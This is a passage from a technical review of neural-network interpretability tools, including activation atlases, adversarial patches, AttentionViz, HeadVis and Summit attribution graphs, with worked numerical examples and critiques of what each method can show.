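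Pasting in a baseball makes the network more likely to answer "shark", as predicted, but this doesn't show that the effect passes through a detector shared with teeth. Switching off that detector and pasting the ball again would help to test that explanation.

Still, I don't think these were lucky finds. I doubt anyone would have tried a baseball on a whale without having seen the display, and the result held across many photographs. But the experiment can't show how often the method works, because the researchers chose the pairs and tested only one network. They also say that not every comparison reveals such patches and not every picture on the display leads to a working one.

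### Optimized patches work better but explain less

Attackers who only want a wrong answer have a stronger method. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let an optimizer design the patch. The program pastes it into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles and adjusts its pixels, much as in feature visualization, to raise this expected value:

average of log P(target class | photograph with the patch)

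Because the patch is optimized for its average effect over many photographs and positions, it also works in scenes that the optimizer never used. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted into photographs as a control, was much less effective than the optimized patches.

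Carter and colleagues accept that such patches are far more reliable than theirs, but that reliability depends partly on having access to the network. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimized ten patches on three networks together, then tested them on others, including InceptionV1. The patches produced the intended class less often on standard networks outside the original three, and almost never on networks trained to resist attacks, although those networks still made other mistakes.

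For someone trying to understand a network, the bigger drawback of an optimized patch is that it rarely suggests a rule. Anyone can use a photograph of a baseball to test the claim that baseballs make the network mistake whales for sharks. A patch of fine, swirling patterns doesn't support a claim like that, and even if part of it resembles an object, the fine patterns may be causing the change in prediction.

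In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made patches by optimizing the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, which tends to produce recognizable shapes. Patches meant to make the network classify a bee as a fly contained coloured circles, so the researchers tried pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. ResNet-50 went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". As with the atlas, a person had to look at the pictures, guess what mattered and test the guess with a natural object.

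They also tried a method inspired by Activation Atlas on Indian and African elephants, and found no sign that feature visualization helped identify useful patches for that pair. The two classes share many features. Optimizing a patch on photographs of the original class takes those shared features into account, which may explain why their own method did better.

### Automating the search

Carter and colleagues expected that a more systematic search would find such patches more effectively than browsing an atlas. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced an automated search called SNAFUE. Given an original class and a target class, it first optimizes artificial patches with an image generator. It then compares their activations near the end of the network with those of 265,457 natural images and picks the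 300 most similar, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class. Finally, it pastes these images into 50 photographs of the original class at random positions and keeps the ten that raise the target class's score most.

The researchers ran the search on ResNet-18, a different network trained on ImageNet. It found working patches for all three of the atlas's class pairs, so these pairs are not vulnerable only in InceptionV1. They then ran it on two larger sets of pairs. In the first, they paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the network most often confused it with. In the second, they tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, because clothing often appears with pedestrians:

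| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked at least half the time | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs where some patch fooled the network on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is a useful check on the atlas experiments. If almost every pair of similar classes has a patch that works on some photograph, changing the prediction for one whale photograph is weak evidence that baseballs are special. The test on 1,000 photographs is much stronger evidence.

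When the researchers cut patches from the centre of target-class photographs and screened them in the same way, 10.4% worked at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches. SNAFUE's patches are no stronger than plain pictures of the target, but they are interesting because they show something other than the target. For example, pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of red or orange cars made it predict "fiddler crab". The researchers attributed the cat result to biases in the training photographs and the car result to how the network represents images, a distinction much like the one between the noodles and the baseball.

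A person still has to interpret the results, and sometimes can't. The patches that changed predictions from redbone to vizsla, both brown dog breeds, variously contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and a person couldn't tell by looking which of these mattered. Other results were not surprising, such as the patches showing African elephants that changed predictions from hippopotamus to Indian elephant.

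### Misleading objects and words in CLIP

Similar weaknesses exist in CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned to match images with their captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how dollar signs added to a picture of a poodle activated a finance neuron and made CLIP classify the picture as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. According to the credits in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the idea of attacking CLIP with words came from the discovery that it was using text in images to classify them. Carter also made activation atlases for that project, but the credits do not link them to this discovery. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*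 (2025) used sparse autoencoders to defend CLIP against such written labels.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) automated the search for misleading objects. The researchers described each neuron's effect on CLIP's output as a short list of words, then looked for words that shared an important neuron with the wrong class. They used a language model to write scenes that combined these words with the right object, and an image generator to draw them. They then removed by hand any image that lacked the right object or contained the wrong one.

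With only two classes to choose from, CLIP misclassified the dog as a deer in about 23 of 100 such images, and the rate for four other pairs was between 5 and 8 in 100. For scenes based on randomly chosen neurons, the error rate was at most about 1 in 100. These rates are lower than those of the baseball and noodle patches, but the generated scenes contain no pasted rectangle, and no one had to browse a map to come up with them.

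## Maps of newer networks: pathology images, cells and language

Carter and colleagues designed Activation Atlas for InceptionV1, which applies learned filters to photographs. Many newer networks are transformers, which treat their input as a sequence of pieces called tokens. A token can be a patch of an image, a gene or a fragment of a word. Each token has its own activation vector, and every layer combines information from the vectors of different tokens. Researchers who map these networks have to decide which vectors to collect and what it should mean for two of them to be close.

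### An atlas of tissue images

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, stayed closest to the original method. They made atlases of UNI, a 24-layer transformer for images of stained tissue, which pathologists examine to diagnose cancer. UNI cuts each image into square patches, turns each patch into a token, and adds a class token that gathers information from all the patches. The researchers left UNI's weights unchanged and trained one extra layer to compute the logits from the final class token.

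Gustav and colleagues collected the class token's vector for each image, whereas Carter and colleagues kept the vector from one random position in each photograph. A cell in the newer atlas therefore represents a kind of image instead of a kind of detail within one. Gustav and colleagues used t-SNE for the layout and otherwise made the grid of averages much as in the original atlas.

They changed the score for feature inversion, however, and minimized the squared distance between the image's vector *h* and the cell's average *v*:

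‖*h* − *v*‖²

In the earlier example, with a target of (3, 4) for fur and grass, an image with exactly that response scores 0, the best possible score. The faint response (0.3, 0.4) scores 20.25, and the very strong fur response (10, 0) scores 65. This formula has no exponent to tune, but the image must match the target's length as well as its direction. Averages tend to be shorter than the vectors being averaged. For example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have length 4, but their average, (2, 2), has length 2.8. The optimization may therefore aim for a weaker response than any real image in the cell produced.

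The team also made class visualizations, which are images optimized to raise the logit of a single class. These don't depend on any average of real activations.

### What four pathologists saw

The first dataset has 100,000 images from 86 slides of colorectal cancer, in nine classes: fat, background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, the connective tissue around a tumour, and the tumour itself. The second covers eleven cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The researchers trained separate classifiers on five, eight and all eleven types. Several of these types are adenocarcinomas, cancers that form gland-like structures, and some, such as adenocarcinomas of the colon and the rectum, are very hard to tell apart.

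Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently labelled real images, class visualizations and atlas cells, giving each picture one class or marking it as uncertain. The researchers measured agreement among the pathologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. A high value means that the pathologists gave the same labels, whether or not those were the intended classes.

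| Pictures | Labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real colorectal images | Nine tissue classes | 0.75 |
| Colorectal class visualizations | Nine tissue classes | 0.31 |
| Colorectal atlas | Nine tissue classes | 0.58 |
| Atlas of five cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas of five cancers | All separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas of eight cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.30 |
| Atlas of eleven cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
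| Atlas of eleven cancers | All separate | 0.11 |

The colorectal atlas was fairly readable. Its tissue types formed coherent regions, although pathologists disagreed on the labels for many individual cells. It was more readable than the class visualizations, possibly because an average of real activations stays close to the data, while maximizing a logit can push an image well beyond it. The pathologists could still usually recognize fat, lymphocytes, normal lining and tumour in the class visualizations. They had more trouble telling smooth muscle from connective tissue, which both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

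The cancer atlases were harder to read. The study's abstract contrasts high agreement on coarse cancer groups (a kappa of 0.82) with low agreement on specific cancers (0.11). These figures come from different atlases, so the gap reflects both finer labels and more cancers. Separating the adenocarcinomas lowers kappa from 0.82 to 0.59 in the atlas of five cancers and from 0.37 to 0.11 in the atlas of eleven. Going from five cancers to eleven with the adenocarcinomas merged lowers it more, by 0.45. Part of that drop may occur because kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, as "adenocarcinoma" probably does in the larger atlases.

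Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlaps in the atlases reflect real similarity between the tissues rather than faults in the visualization. This is partly convincing, because the pathologists also agreed less on real images of the cancers that look alike. But the generated pictures must have lost some information, since agreement on the nine tissue classes was lower for both kinds of generated picture than for real images. The classifier for all eleven cancers was right 86% of the time, so UNI's last layer separates them much better than the pathologists could from the atlas. The atlas shows layer 14, where the cancers may not yet be as distinct.

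The researchers chose that layer after inspecting all 24 in the colorectal classifier. Early layers barely separated the tissues, while late ones gave detailed but fragmented maps. The agreement figures therefore come from a layer chosen partly because its map was easy to read.

The team also labelled each atlas cell automatically, using attributions to the classes. On the colorectal atlas, these labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. This suggests that the tissue people saw in an atlas cell was roughly the class that its activations supported. The study includes no test like the baseball patch, so it doesn't show that adding a feature from the atlas to a real image would change the prediction. Gustav and colleagues describe the pictures as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

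### Features of cells that have no neighbours

An atlas of averaged vectors also doesn't show which separate features each vector contains. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) maps the features themselves in two models of single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Both are transformers that use genes as tokens and were trained on the gene activity of at least 30 million cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the genes with their activity levels.

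Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. In Geneformer, each autoencoder represents a vector of 1,152 numbers as a combination of 32 features from a list of 4,608. Across all layers, Geneformer had 82,525 usable features and scGPT had 24,527. Kendiukhov interpreted each feature using genes instead of an optimized picture, comparing the 20 genes that activated it most with databases of known gene groups. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer responded most to genes involved in cell division. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one known group.

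Every feature also has a direction, the vector it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. Kendiukhov gave these directions to UMAP and got clouds with no structure. The average cosine between two directions was 0.0007, and most pairs were almost at right angles. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2 × cosine), which is 1.41 for a right angle. In Geneformer the typical cosine was between about −0.04 and 0.04, so a typical pair was between 1.39 and 1.44 apart. UMAP arranges points by the distances between them, so it can show little structure when those distances are nearly equal.

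An average near zero doesn't rule out close neighbours, because hundreds of small, tight clusters would give the same result. But Kendiukhov also grouped the features by when they were active, and found that those in the same group pointed in only slightly more similar directions than those in different groups.

These groups became the basis of a new map. For each pair of features *i* and *j*, Kendiukhov computed the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they are active together than chance would predict:

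PMI(*i*, *j*) = log₂ [ P(*i* and *j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*)) ]

Two features that are each active for 1% of the genes in the sample should both be active for about 0.01% if they are unrelated. If the real figure is 0.16%, they coincide 16 times as often as expected, and their PMI is 4. Kendiukhov linked pairs with a high enough PMI and used an algorithm to find modules, which are groups of features with many links among them. There were 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12. Geneformer's first layer had modules for cell division, metabolism and immune signalling, among others. By layer 11, the modules covered broader processes such as cell differentiation.

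Kendiukhov drew the map with a force-directed layout, in which links pull features together while all the features push one another apart. The modules appear as separate islands, partly because the layout left out the links between modules. A separate map based only on the database labels is better evidence that the modules are meaningful, because its clusters partly matched the modules.

Kendiukhov also switched off 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer, one at a time. This typically changed the outputs for genes in the feature's labelled group 2.4 times as much as the outputs for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, but it used the same made-up activity level for every gene, which may have hidden a difference.

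Another experiment used cells in which biologists had suppressed a single gene. Some of these genes encode transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the changed features matched the genes that a transcription factor is known to control for only 3 of 48 factors, and training the autoencoder on more varied tissue raised this only to 5. A link on the map therefore means that two features tend to be active together, but it is weak evidence of whether one gene controls another.

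### When UMAP of directions does show clusters

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) used UMAP on the same kind of directions and did see clusters. They trained two versions of ALBERT, a small language model, to detect signs of suicide risk in online posts. One was trained on real Reddit posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and synthetic ones that covered more topics. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the last layer and coloured each feature by the topic for which it was most active on average.

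The version trained only on real posts had few, scattered features for immigration, perfectionism and family issues. The version trained with added posts had more of these features, and they often formed compact regions. The researchers take this as a sign that the added posts gave the model clearer representations of these topics.

The two studies' maps use different kinds of closeness:

| | Ghanadian and colleagues | Kendiukhov's final map |
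|---|---|---|
| Nearby features | Contribute similar vectors to the layer | Tend to be active for the same genes in the same cells |
| What this leaves open | Whether they are ever active together | Whether their directions are similar |
| Colour | Topic with the highest average activation | Module found from the links |

Two features for different kinds of family conflict could have similar directions but never be active in the same post. They would be neighbours on the first kind of map and have no link on the second. Features for a hospital and a medical bill might often be active together even though their directions are unrelated.

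Neither study explains why one set of directions clustered and the other didn't. ALBERT's last layer serves a narrow task, so its autoencoder may have split a few broad concepts into many similar features. The colours can also mislead, because every feature gets a topic even if it is only slightly more associated with that topic than with the next one.

Ghanadian and colleagues supported the maps with a measurement that needs no projection. For each topic, they averaged the feature activations over posts on that topic and over unrelated Reddit posts, then computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two averages. Training on the mixture raised the distance from 0.20 to 0.47 for family issues and from 0.02 to 0.20 for immigration. The distance fell slightly for hopelessness and unemployment.

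However, the posts on each topic were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real. A model trained partly on synthetic posts may have become better at recognizing their style, which would also increase the distance. Comparing synthetic posts on a topic with synthetic posts on other subjects would help rule this out. The researchers also warn that the clusters may depend on UMAP's settings, and suggest changing the features directly to see which affect the predictions.

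### Queries, keys and attention

The maps so far show what a network represents at a token, but not how information moves between tokens. In a transformer, this happens through attention heads, and each layer has several. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a kind of "attention atlas" of these heads, partly inspired by Activation Atlas.

A head multiplies each token's vector by one learned matrix to get its query and by another to get its key. The query roughly represents the information relevant to the token, and the key represents the information the token can provide. The head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, then dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax turns the scores for each query into weights, called attention, which determine how much information that query's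 token takes from each of the others.

Suppose the query for "car" is (2, 0), and the keys for "red" and "the" are (1, 1) and (0, 3). If we ignore the division, the scores are 2 and 0, so "car" gives 0.88 of its attention to "red" and 0.12 to "the".

Earlier displays mostly showed attention weights for one sentence at a time. AttentionViz collects the queries and keys of one head over many sentences and places them all on one plane using a method such as t-SNE or UMAP. A query should then be close to the keys it attends to. But the query vectors often lie far from the key vectors or differ greatly from them in length, so Yeh and colleagues adjust them in two ways that leave the attention unchanged.

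They first add the same vector to every key so that the keys and queries have the same centre. In the example, adding (1, −2) gives keys of (2, −1) and (1, 1). The scores become 4 and 2, which the softmax turns into the same weights as before. They can also multiply all the queries by a number and divide all the keys by it without changing any dot product. They choose the number that makes closeness correspond best to a high dot product.

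With these adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.94 for the language model BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a closer pair always has a higher dot product. These correlations appear to use distances measured before the t-SNE or UMAP projection, so closeness on the screen may be less reliable.

### Spirals, clumps and colours

AttentionViz shows a small plot for each of a model's 144 attention heads, and the plot's shape often indicates what the head does. The plots for some heads in BERT's third layer form spirals. Colouring the points by position showed that the spirals follow word order, and plots of single sentences confirmed that in these heads each token attends mainly to the next. Small separate clumps also indicated attention based on position. Where queries and keys overlapped heavily, tokens attended to themselves or to other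 copies of the same word.

For a vision transformer, the researchers made synthetic images with gradual changes in colour and brightness. One head arranged grey patches by brightness and another arranged coloured patches by hue, regardless of their position in the image. In another head, each patch attended only to itself. The team also checked that head's weights, which are stronger evidence than the plot alone, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the query and key matrices, so the two had learned nearly the same thing.

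In GPT-2, many heads directed most of their attention to the first token, especially in later layers. The AttentionViz paper cites an earlier suggestion that a head does this when the text contains nothing relevant to it. A map of such a head mostly shows this default behavior, so AttentionViz lets users hide the first token.

One expert whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The display also doesn't show what information an attention head moves from the positions it attends to. The team suggested connecting the maps to interventions, and later work has done so.

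### From maps of attention to tests

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who worked on AttentionViz, also worked on *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for the part of the queries and keys that makes a head attend to a particular kind of word. They gave the language model Llama 3.1-8B lists of items followed by a category, such as fruits. For certain heads, they multiplied every entry of the query by every entry of a key and averaged the resulting tables, once for keys of items in the category and once for keys of other items. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves what is specific to a match. For each of five categories, the result was a single direction in the queries and one in the keys.

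Words plotted along these directions formed clear clusters by category, and the queries were arranged the same way as the keys. The researchers then swapped this part of the keys between words from different categories, such as a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved to the other word, far more than when they swapped random directions. Some attention stayed, so these directions don't account for everything the head does. The method also works only for features somebody has thought of, whereas the plots in AttentionViz can reveal patterns nobody was looking for.

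*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attention patterns. It treats the grid of attention weights between 256 tokens as a picture and trains a vision model to fill in hidden parts of such pictures. The 72 million pictures came from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The vision model's summaries of the patterns predicted whether a code completion would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Switching off selected attention heads improved the completions by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made performance collapse.

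The closest interactive successor to AttentionViz is HeadVis, which Anthropic researchers described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the tool covered more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia by June 2026. Users pick a head from a chart of all the heads in a model and see the texts on which it is most active. They can also plot its queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which shows the points from the angle at which they spread out most. The code Anthropic released, *headvis*, also offers UMAP.

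One head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 formed three clusters in these plots. It links the parts of long words, links each line break to an earlier one, and links the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model processes as "1" and "776". When the researchers tested each year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the plot had suggested the same behaviour across the whole range.

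Another head, which helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, formed one continuous cloud, so the plot did not show whether the head had one behaviour or several. Luger and colleagues then used a method related to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention through pairs of features. The results suggested that the head attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant, in dialogues as well as in multiple-choice questions. They think this is a single behaviour but are not fully convinced. They use the plots only to generate hypotheses, since clusters may reflect differences that have no effect on attention.

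They tested one such hypothesis on a head that is active mostly for place names. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", so neither the word itself nor its position would have explained the link.

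## Summit: a graph of the neurons behind each class

Summit shows how one layer feeds the next, which an activation atlas does not, and it uses individual neurons instead of the atlas's cells. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it produces an attribution graph of InceptionV1. The graph shows the neurons that are most often strongly active for that class, with lines showing which neurons in one layer contribute most to those in the next. Hohman and colleagues built Summit at Georgia Tech using all 1.2 million training photographs instead of a random sample.

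Summit builds its attribution graphs by counting how often each neuron is among the most active in its layer and how often each link is among the strongest. The name "attribution graph" is a little misleading, because Summit doesn't multiply activations by gradients as Activation Atlas does. The graphs don't summarize attention either. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, and the heatmaps that computer-vision researchers also call "attention" highlight the parts of one photograph that matter to a prediction.

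### Counting active neurons

For each photograph, the program takes the largest value in every neuron's activation map. In mixed4c, this reduces 100,352 activations to 512 numbers, one per neuron. Hohman and colleagues preferred the maximum to the average because an average can make a relevant neuron look weak, for example when a dog's ear fills only a small part of the picture.

The program then divides each maximum by the sum of all the maxima in the layer to get each neuron's share. It records neurons, largest share first, as long as their shares add up to no more than 3%. Suppose the maxima for one photograph add up to 1,000 and the four largest are 14, 9, 6 and 5. The program records the first three neurons, which have 2.9% of the total, but not the fourth, which would bring this to 3.4%. If another photograph had the same total but its largest maxima were all 5, the program would record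 six neurons.

The researchers chose the 3% rule after seeing that most photographs strongly activate a few neurons and weakly activate many. Always keeping the same number of neurons would be simpler, but it would keep too many when one neuron is much more active than the rest and too few when many are about equally active.

Finally, for each class, the program counts how many photographs have each neuron on their list. In a class with 1,300 photographs, a neuron's count can range from 0 to 1,300. The count does not depend on how strong the activation was, so the last neuron on a photograph's list counts as much as the first.

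### Counting links between layers

A neuron's activation map is a sum of contributions from all the neurons in the layer before. Leaving out the final step, in which the network replaces negative totals with zero, the sum is:

*Yⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* (*Xᵢ* ∗ *Kᵢⱼ*)

Here *Xᵢ* is the activation map of neuron *i* in the earlier layer, and *Kᵢⱼ* is the slice of neuron *j*'s filter that applies to that map. The symbol ∗ is convolution, which slides a filter across a map. Each term in the sum is a grid of numbers showing how much neuron *i* adds to neuron *j* at each position. Summit takes the largest number in this grid as the influence of *i* on *j*.

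With made-up numbers and only three positions, the influences on a neuron for hands holding a fish might be:

| Earlier neuron | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Scales | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Fur | −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

For every photograph and every neuron in the later layer, the program records the five earlier neurons with the most influence. It keeps a fixed number here because influence values were less often concentrated in a few neurons. For each class, it then counts the photographs in which each link made the top five. InceptionV1's modules also contain inner layers, so some links between the main layers take two steps. Summit gives such a link the smaller of the two steps' counts.

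### PageRank and the final cut

The counts produce a graph for each class with a few thousand neurons and a few hundred thousand links, far too many to display. Summit uses Personalized PageRank to choose which to show.

Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages by the links between them. Imagine a walker who moves from neuron to neuron, usually along a link, and takes links with high counts more often. Now and then the walker jumps to a new neuron instead. In ordinary PageRank, these jumps are equally likely to land anywhere. The personalized version favours some destinations, and in Summit these are the neurons with high activation counts for the class. A neuron's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

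score(*v*) = (1 − *d*) × *p*(*v*) + *d* × Σ*ᵤ* score(*u*) × *w*(*u*, *v*) / *W*(*u*)

In this formula, *p*(*v*) is the chance that a jump lands on *v*, *w*(*u*, *v*) is the count on the link from *u* to *v*, and *W*(*u*) is the total count on all links leaving *u*. The chance of following a link instead of jumping is *d*, which is usually 0.85.

Suppose a "hand" neuron receives 2% of the jumps, and its only incoming link comes from a "fingers" neuron with a score of 0.03. If that link accounts for 900 of the 1,000 counts leaving "fingers", the score for "hand" is 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.03 × 0.9, or about 0.026, of which about 0.023 comes through the link. PageRank can therefore raise the score of a moderately active neuron if very active neurons feed it.

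The scores depend on one another, so Summit applies the formula 100 times. Before it starts, it divides each activation count by the highest count in the same layer, partly to avoid a bias against the first and last layers, which have neighbours on only one side. Afterwards, it goes through each layer from the highest score down and keeps neurons until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. These neurons and the links between them form the attribution graph.

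Hohman and colleagues chose the 3%, top-five and 7.5% settings by looking at how the values were distributed. They say the settings made little difference when there were many photographs, but give no measurements. Computing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

### Three linked views

Summit runs in a web browser and shows results in three views. The Embedding View draws each class as a dot and uses UMAP to place classes with similar activation counts close together. Users can switch between layers and watch the dots move. The program starts each layer's layout from the positions in the previous layer, which makes the layouts easier to compare than separate activation atlases.

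Below it, the Class Sidebar lists all classes by similarity to the selected one. It also shows the network's accuracy on each class and a small histogram of the probabilities it assigned, so users can quickly find classes on which it performs badly.

The main display, the Attribution Graph View, arranges the selected neurons in rows, with mixed3a at the bottom and mixed5b at the top. A feature visualization represents each neuron, and its size reflects the neuron's activation count. Thicker lines represent links with higher counts. Hovering over a neuron highlights its links and shows ten photograph patches that activate it most, which helps when the feature visualization is hard to interpret. A slider hides the less important neurons.

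### Fish, horse carts and bears

The graph for "tench" contains many neurons for fingers, hands and people in its early layers, but none for fish or water. The first detectors for fish and scales appear in mixed4d. These respond to the body of the fish, and the researchers found no neurons for its eyes, face or fins. They also found that most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. They concluded that the network represents a tench as a combination of people and brown, scaly fish bodies.

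For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph has no neurons for people and few for parts of a fish. Its neurons mostly detect textures such as stripes and quills. A strongly active neuron that detects an orange fish in water appears only in the final layers, and it draws on the neurons for stripes and quills.

In the Embedding View, some classes also moved a long way between layers, especially those that combine two kinds of thing. In early layers, "horsecart" was near machines such as harvesters, threshers and snowploughs. In the middle layers it moved towards bison, wild boar and oxen, and in the last layer it returned to the machines. The attribution graph for "horsecart" includes people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, in later layers, horses with saddles and harness. UMAP can exaggerate such movements, so the similarity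 scores in the sidebar, which don't depend on the projection, are a useful check.

The researchers also compared the graphs for "black bear" and "brown bear", which share many neurons in mixed4c, including some for bears in general. Closer to the output, the graphs have separate neurons for black and brown fur and for the two kinds of bear's face. Hohman and colleagues infer that the network distinguishes the bears by colour, as a person might. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by recolouring the fur in photographs of brown bears and checking whether the network's answer changes.

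Summit also revealed five neurons that were strongly active whatever the photograph showed. One of them, neuron 67 in mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. The researchers checked these neurons by hand on more than 100 classes and by computer on every class, then removed the five neurons and regenerated every graph.

### Strongly active does not mean influential

Those five neurons show a weakness in Summit's method, which rated them as important for many classes although they carried no useful information about any of them. The researchers noticed them because they appeared everywhere and their pictures made little sense. A neuron with a sensible picture could be just as irrelevant to a class and much harder to spot.

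Neurons for people would appear in the tench graph even if they had no effect on the "tench" score. InceptionV1 needs them for classes such as "bow tie" and "basketball", so they will be active in any photograph that shows a person, as most tench photographs do. The lionfish comparison doesn't show whether they affect the score, because photographs without people would produce a graph without these neurons in either case.

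Summit can't distinguish these possibilities, because its graph has no node for the class's logit. PageRank starts from the active neurons and follows the links between them, but doesn't measure how much any neuron contributes to the logit. That contribution would have been easy to calculate in mixed5b, since the logits are weighted sums of each neuron's average activation. Summit uses the maximum activation instead, which can rank neurons in the wrong order. A neuron with an activation of 49 at one position and zero at the other 48 has an average of 1, while a neuron with an activation of 10 everywhere has an average of 10. Summit ranks the first neuron higher, but if their weights are equal, the second contributes ten times as much.

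Taking maxima also hides inhibition. In the earlier table, the fur neuron strongly suppresses the neuron for hands holding a fish, but its largest contribution is the zero at position 3, so its influence is 0. Such a link will almost never rank in the top five, even though evidence against a class can matter as much as evidence for it. The influence score also ignores what other neurons contribute at the same position. The fingers neuron would still have an influence of 4 if other neurons at position 1 subtracted so much that the later neuron did not activate there.

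Hohman and colleagues didn't test whether switching off neurons, or covering the hands in tench photographs, would change the predictions. They also report no controlled user study. They presented Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and discussed long-term trials on those researchers' own models, but the paper contains no evidence that Summit helps people find more faults or find them faster.

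### The fingers in a second network

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) provides better evidence that fingers can count towards "tench". It introduced BagNets, a different kind of network that classifies a photograph without considering how its parts fit together. A BagNet scores each small patch for every class, then averages the scores over all patches to get the logits, so each patch's contribution can be calculated exactly. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right class was among the top five for 87.6% of photographs, close to InceptionV1's 89.5%.

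The researchers searched the validation photographs for the patches that raised each class's logit most. For "tench", these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Like Hohman and colleagues, they found that people in the photographs typically hold the fish up as a trophy. They also found patches that supported the wrong class. For example, text on T-shirts and websites counted as evidence for "book jacket", and typewriter keys for handheld computers.

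This shows that fingers raise the tench logit in a BagNet, while Summit shows only that finger neurons are active in InceptionV1. Together, the two results do not prove that fingers raise the tench logit in InceptionV1. A 33-pixel patch can rarely contain a whole fish, so a BagNet may have to rely on fingers more than a network that can recognize the fish's shape.

Still, Brendel and Bethge found considerable overlap between BagNets and ordinary networks. They covered the parts of photographs that BagNets scored highest and measured how the predictions of VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 changed. Covering these parts lowered the predicted class's probability more than covering parts chosen by several attribution methods that had access to those networks' internals. The deeper networks were less sensitive to losing small patches. The experiment didn't include InceptionV1, but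 fingers probably do contribute to its "tench" score, though how much is unknown.

### Attribution graphs for language models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a different kind of attribution graph that includes the output, and used it to trace how a language model chooses its next token. The team included Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who had worked on Activation Atlas.

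Between its attention layers, a transformer has multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. Their neurons are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the input. In the version they use, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

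Their largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical token. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, replacing all the MLPs with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged for only about half of the test prompts, which excluded those the model found very easy.

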